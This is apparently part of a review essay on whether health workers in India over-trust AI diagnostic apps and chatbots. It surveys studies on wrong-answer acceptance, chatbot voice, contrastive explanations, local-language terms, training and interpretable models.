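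Most research on health workers' trust in AI has the same weakness of relying on what the workers say about their trust. The review *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* covered 27 studies, 19 of which used semi-structured interviews.

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) ran a more direct test in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*. Vashistha also worked on both of Okolo's field studies. In August 2024, the team showed 61 health workers in rural Rajasthan mock-ups of chatbot answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and asked whether they would follow the advice. On routine questions with a clear answer, such as when to give a vaccine, the workers said they would follow 84.7 percent of the correct answers and 58.7 percent of the wrong ones. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital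 birth, they said they would follow 61.7 percent of the wrong answers.

This casts doubt on whether the fifteen workers who were sure in 2020 that they would notice an error were right. Those workers were different women, in another state, judging a diagnosis instead of written advice. But the routine questions in Rajasthan came from the health workers' own training curriculum, so they should have done best on those.

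The chatbot's manner greatly affected how often workers followed its wrong answers. Wadhwa and colleagues gave it four voices that conveyed the same information. Workers most liked the voice that told stories about fellow health workers, and they followed 90 percent of its wrong answers to routine questions and all of its wrong answers to harder ones. They least liked the voice of the health department, and followed 9.1 percent of its wrong answers to routine questions and 7.1 percent to harder ones. One worker said the official style made her slow down and compare the answer with what she knew. Another accepted false advice that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard of this rule, but the chatbot told her a colleague from her own health centre had given the same advice, and she supposed it was an update.

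The percentages for each voice are uncertain because each rests on only about 15 answers; 7.1 percent is what one acceptance in 14 would give. The "wrong" answers to the harder questions are also debatable. One was to stop pressing a family that refuses a hospital birth, which an experienced worker might choose because she knows the family. Nobody judged the same advice without a chatbot, so some workers may already have held the mistaken belief. Still, the difference between the friendly and the official voice is too large for chance alone to explain, and it appeared on both kinds of question.

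None of these chatbot answers came with a LIME or SHAP diagram. The workers judged the answers by who seemed to be speaking, which requires no knowledge of AI. A reassuring voice can therefore cause overreliance even if a developer gets every diagram right.

Some chatbots pass difficult questions to a nurse, who can correct the answer, but this shifts the burden to the nurse. According to *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), Ramjee and colleagues found that nurses who answered such questions for one health workers' chatbot worried about their workload and about who would be accountable.

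## The remedies Okolo proposes and the evidence for them

A jaundice app may report severe jaundice in a baby who looks only slightly yellow to the health worker. She then risks sending the family on an expensive, needless trip to hospital if she trusts the app, or missing a dangerous illness if she ignores it. Okolo and co-authors propose several changes that might help her, from the wording on the screen to the way a project chooses its goals. They have tested almost none of these changes apart from the redesigned jaundice pictures.

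### Explanations that invite doubt

In the jaundice study, Okolo and colleagues object that current explanation methods give users no way to rebut a wrong prediction. They suggest finding out what health workers do when a rapid test is inconclusive. A worker might repeat the test, go by the patient's symptoms or refer the patient to a clinic, and an app could guide her through similar steps. They would combine this "uncertainty procedure" with contrastive explanations, which give the reason for one answer instead of another. For example, the app could show that it predicted severe rather than moderate jaundice because the baby's palms and soles are yellow, and the worker could then check them herself.

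Experiments on overreliance give this idea some support. Okolo and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as evidence that explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance with "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking for their own judgment first. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people relied less on wrong answers when explanations took less effort to understand and check. Looking at a baby's feet takes far less effort than interpreting a SHAP diagram. But the participants in the two 2021 experiments were mainly online workers in the United States, and they were not assessing a sick child.

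The comparison with rapid tests is imperfect because an inconclusive test usually looks inconclusive, while an app can display a wrong diagnosis with high confidence. The worker then has no prompt to start the procedure. Double-checking every result would avoid this problem, but it would take time, and she might soon start skipping it.

Some of the workers' habits are also not worth copying. Taking a second photograph in the same bad light will probably produce the same mistake, and repeating a test until it gives the expected answer, as workers described in 2020, is no better.

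Okolo and colleagues also want contrastive explanations to use examples from health workers' own experience. But in research on chatbots in Rajasthan, workers accepted nearly all the wrong answers that came with stories about colleagues, which is a reason for caution. Wadhwa and colleagues recommend changing a chatbot's voice to suit the situation. They would judge it by "calibrated trust", meaning that people follow correct advice and resist incorrect advice. The official voice did better by this standard, but switching to it only for hard questions would leave workers exposed to wrong answers to easy ones.

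### A test of contrastive advice

A chatbot experiment in Raghunath's *Please Mind the Sociotechnical Gap* (2025) came close to testing contrastive explanations, though not with health workers. In July 2024, Raghunath recruited two groups of 100 staff at Microsoft Research in Bangalore, from engineers to kitchen and security workers. The participants compared scripted conversations about a cold, a tension headache and a child's viral diarrhoea.

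One chatbot followed clinical guidelines. Another made the same correct diagnoses but recommended an unneeded antibiotic, injection or antidiarrheal drug, all of which doctors in India often overprescribe. The first group chose between the two. For the second group, the guideline chatbot also explained why it was not recommending the familiar treatment. In the conversation about the cold, for example, it said that antibiotics are for bacterial infections.

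| Participants | Preferred guideline chatbot without the reason | Preferred guideline chatbot with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| University degree | 32 of 50 | 50 of 53 |
| Grades 4 to 12 | 14 of 50 | 35 of 47 |

The groups were convenience samples, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The result shows that a short verbal contrast can work for people with little schooling. The SHAP-style jaundice screen also contrasted alternatives, but it used pictures, which health workers misread.

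The added reason helped, perhaps because it was about medicine rather than how the chatbot worked. Okolo and colleagues likewise found that health workers wanted to know which symptoms had led to a diagnosis, not which parts of the image the model had used.

However, the reason always came with correct advice. One participant said, "More reasoning is more trustworthy", and a confident argument for an unnecessary antibiotic might have persuaded people just as well. The experiment therefore supports using contrastive explanations to make good advice acceptable, but it didn't test whether they help people reject bad advice, which is what Okolo and colleagues want them to do. Testing that would require giving health workers equally clear reasons for right and wrong diagnoses and counting how often they followed each.

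### Plain words in local languages

Okolo and colleagues called the jaundice app's output a "prediction" instead of a "decision" so that workers would not take it for a firm diagnosis. One worker read the Hindi word they used, *bhavishyavaanee*, as "prophecy" and understood that the output was not a firm diagnosis, but someone else might think a prophecy is certain to come true.

To avoid such problems, Okolo and colleagues propose that researchers in different regions compile a dictionary of AI terms, with simple definitions and translations into local languages and dialects. Developers could then build the translations into explanation software. As existing efforts, they mention a Slovenian dictionary of AI terms and a YouTube series in which Wuraola Oyewusi introduces AI concepts in Yoruba, a language widely spoken in Nigeria. They also want explanations for health workers to leave out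 decimals and minus signs, and they call for research on audio.

A dictionary would mainly help translators and developers. The worker with the doubtful diagnosis needs a sentence without AI vocabulary, such as "This may be severe jaundice, and a doctor should check the baby today", rather than a Hindi term for "feature importance". Translating a term also can't teach someone an unfamiliar concept. In the jaundice study, workers understood the app's confidence no better in words than in percentages.

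A chatbot must also interpret the user's questions correctly. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) describes tests of an antidepressant decision aid on simulated patients. The tool's top-ranked retrieval was right in 81.9 percent of cases when the simulated patient had proficient health literacy, but in 47.6 percent when health literacy was limited. Real patients may differ from simulated ones, but a drop this large suggests that simplifying a chatbot's answers is not enough if it misinterprets the question.

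Neither this study nor Raghunath's tested spoken explanations. Raghunath's team read conversations aloud to participants who were uncomfortable reading, but reported no comparison between listeners and readers.

### Training and guided use

Many workers in the jaundice study said that training would make the explanations more useful. Okolo and colleagues suggest short tutorials or guided first sessions, like those in other apps, that use comparisons from the workers' own experience. For example, a worker who has seen a thermometer give an absurd reading already knows that machines can be wrong. The 2022 review by Okolo and colleagues also recommends data-literacy training for the intended users of AI systems.

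The jaundice study adds that training should "complement but not replace" the development of more user-friendly explanations. If training replaced that work, developers could leave a confusing screen unchanged and expect each new health worker to learn it. Training might also not help a worker with the doubtful diagnosis, because she could learn what the circles in the diagram mean and still assume that the app is right.

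Health workers in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong answers even on their own curriculum, so knowing the subject isn't enough protection. *We Are Tired of Explaining* cites a study of 146 health workers in Bihar that shows a similar gap between knowledge and action. The workers knew that family pressure and community beliefs often made people reject advice, but when asked how they would respond, they usually talked about the health benefits. A quiz after a tutorial could therefore misrepresent what workers would do on a home visit.

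Training much more intensive than an in-app tutorial has had some success with related skills. The same paper describes a twelve-month South African program that taught lay HIV counsellors a method of talking with patients about changing their behaviour. It included roleplay, feedback on recorded conversations and quarterly refresher sessions. Counsellors who completed the program improved, although this leaves out anyone who dropped out.

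Language models might make such practice cheaper, but the Rajasthan study of AI roleplay could not show whether practicing with a chatbot works, because each health worker took a simulated phone call before trying the chatbot. The researchers recommend that a training chatbot describe what a worker did in a conversation instead of prescribing the right reply, because workers may treat scripted answers as definitive. A comparable exercise for the jaundice app could include some wrong results and have workers decide when to overrule the app.

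### Models that people can read

Okolo and Lin recommend inherently interpretable models, partly because post-hoc explanations can be unreliable and misleading. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known advocate of this position, argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with models people can read. She reasons that an explanation that matched a complex model in every case could replace the model, and that any other explanation is wrong about some cases, without the user knowing which. With a readable model, the health worker could find the step she disagreed with and check it.

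The main objection to simpler models is that they may be less accurate, as Okolo and Lin acknowledge. Rudin denies that this is generally true, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age or blood pressure. Even the aid researcher Okolo and Lin interviewed, who put accuracy first, said a simple regression with only 20 features worked "pretty well".

Comparing only the models leaves out the health worker who uses them. In a hypothetical example, an opaque app is right about 90 of 100 babies, and a worker who always follows it makes 90 correct decisions. A readable app is right about only 86, but the worker catches seven of its 14 errors and wrongly overrules two of its correct results, so she makes 91 correct decisions. If she caught only three errors, she would do better with the opaque app. Choosing between the two would require knowing how often health workers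 catch errors and how often they introduce new ones, and none of Okolo's studies measured either.

Photographs are a harder case than tables of measurements, because a single pixel means nothing to a health worker. For jaundice, developers could use an image model to judge whether each area of the baby's body was yellow, then use a simple rule to turn those judgments into a result. The worker couldn't follow the image model's calculations, but she could check each judgment by looking at the baby. The rule would still have to be more accurate than Kramer's rule, which often disagrees with blood tests.

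This approach won't work when people can't see the signs that the model uses. Raghunath and colleagues built a model to help health workers in Nepal screen for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that comes and goes. Between episodes, a heart recording looks healthy even to a cardiologist. The model learned from 267,614 recordings and was 71 percent accurate at identifying people with the condition. A health worker would need to doubt many of its results but couldn't check them by looking at the recording, so a plan for further tests would help her more than an explanation.

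### Culture, power and the goals of a project

Okolo and Lin also call for "sociotechnical" explainability, which takes in the user's language, culture and ability to challenge a decision as well as the model's calculations. Okolo (2023), in *Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI*, develops part of this idea. The paper borrows the term "intercultural ethics" from Richard Evanoff, for whom it means the process by which people from different cultures negotiate the norms that govern relations between them. Okolo recommends four things:

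- Involve users through workshops, focus groups, interviews and feedback sessions.
- Study what ideas such as privacy, fairness and accountability mean locally. Where families share phones, for example, an app should not assume a single user.
- Address differences of power, both between researchers and communities and within communities, where age, caste, gender and religion matter.
- Test explanations in real settings with local organisations.

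The most important power imbalance for the health worker may be the one between her and the health program that gave her the app. Inviting her to a design workshop won't help much if her supervisor later criticises her for overruling the app. Okolo recommends ways for people to give feedback and for developers to audit systems, but does not say who would have to act on a complaint.

In the jaundice study, dropping red on local staff's advice avoided one misreading, but the yellow that replaced it was open to another. Designers therefore need to test what users understand even after consulting local experts.

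Other researchers share Okolo's general view. Effoduh (2024), in *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI*, argues that principles such as explainability need a context-driven approach to work in practice. Singh, Slupczynski and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Explainability Within the Context of Global South in XAI*, planned to work with marginalised communities in India to design explanations for decisions such as who gets a bank loan or seeds. Their paper and Okolo's are both proposals, so neither shows that the approach leads to better decisions.

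Okolo and Lin make the most specific suggestion, which is for social projects to use a process similar to one that the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. Those organizations used input from 1,000 Americans to draft a "constitution", a set of principles to guide Anthropic's language model. In Okolo and Lin's version, developers would explain a project to the community, people would identify what they agreed and disagreed with, and the group would settle on goals to guide the project's development and evaluation. They would also discuss which outcomes would be fair and how the system should explain its decisions.

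A language model can learn from written principles, but developers of a jaundice classifier would have to turn them into technical choices. A community could help with some of these choices. For instance, it could discuss how many unnecessary hospital trips would be worth making to avoid missing one severe case, and developers could set the app's threshold accordingly. But the process starts with developers explaining an AI project to people who may never have heard of AI, and that is the problem the process is supposed to help solve. Okolo and Lin also don't include a step where the community could reject the project.

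Okolo and her coauthors also propose changing researchers' incentives. The 2022 review calls for more funding and more credit for replication and practical use. Okolo and Lin think it may help if conferences ask reviewers to consider explainability, but they worry that this could impose Western ideas of responsible AI on researchers elsewhere. Asking reviewers to do this could also lead researchers to produce more SHAP charts that users never see.

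Okolo and Lin's more serious warning about their own proposals is that better explanations could help justify the continued use of harmful tools. They say explanations should not be used to validate uses of AI that may worsen bias, such as facial recognition in refugee settlements and aid distribution. A health program could similarly misuse explanations by arguing that a worker who followed an app's wrong diagnosis is to blame because the app gave her its reasons. Okolo's ethics paper also advises considering approaches that don't use AI. For a baby with suspected jaundice, a bilirubin test and transport to a clinic might help more than a better explanation.
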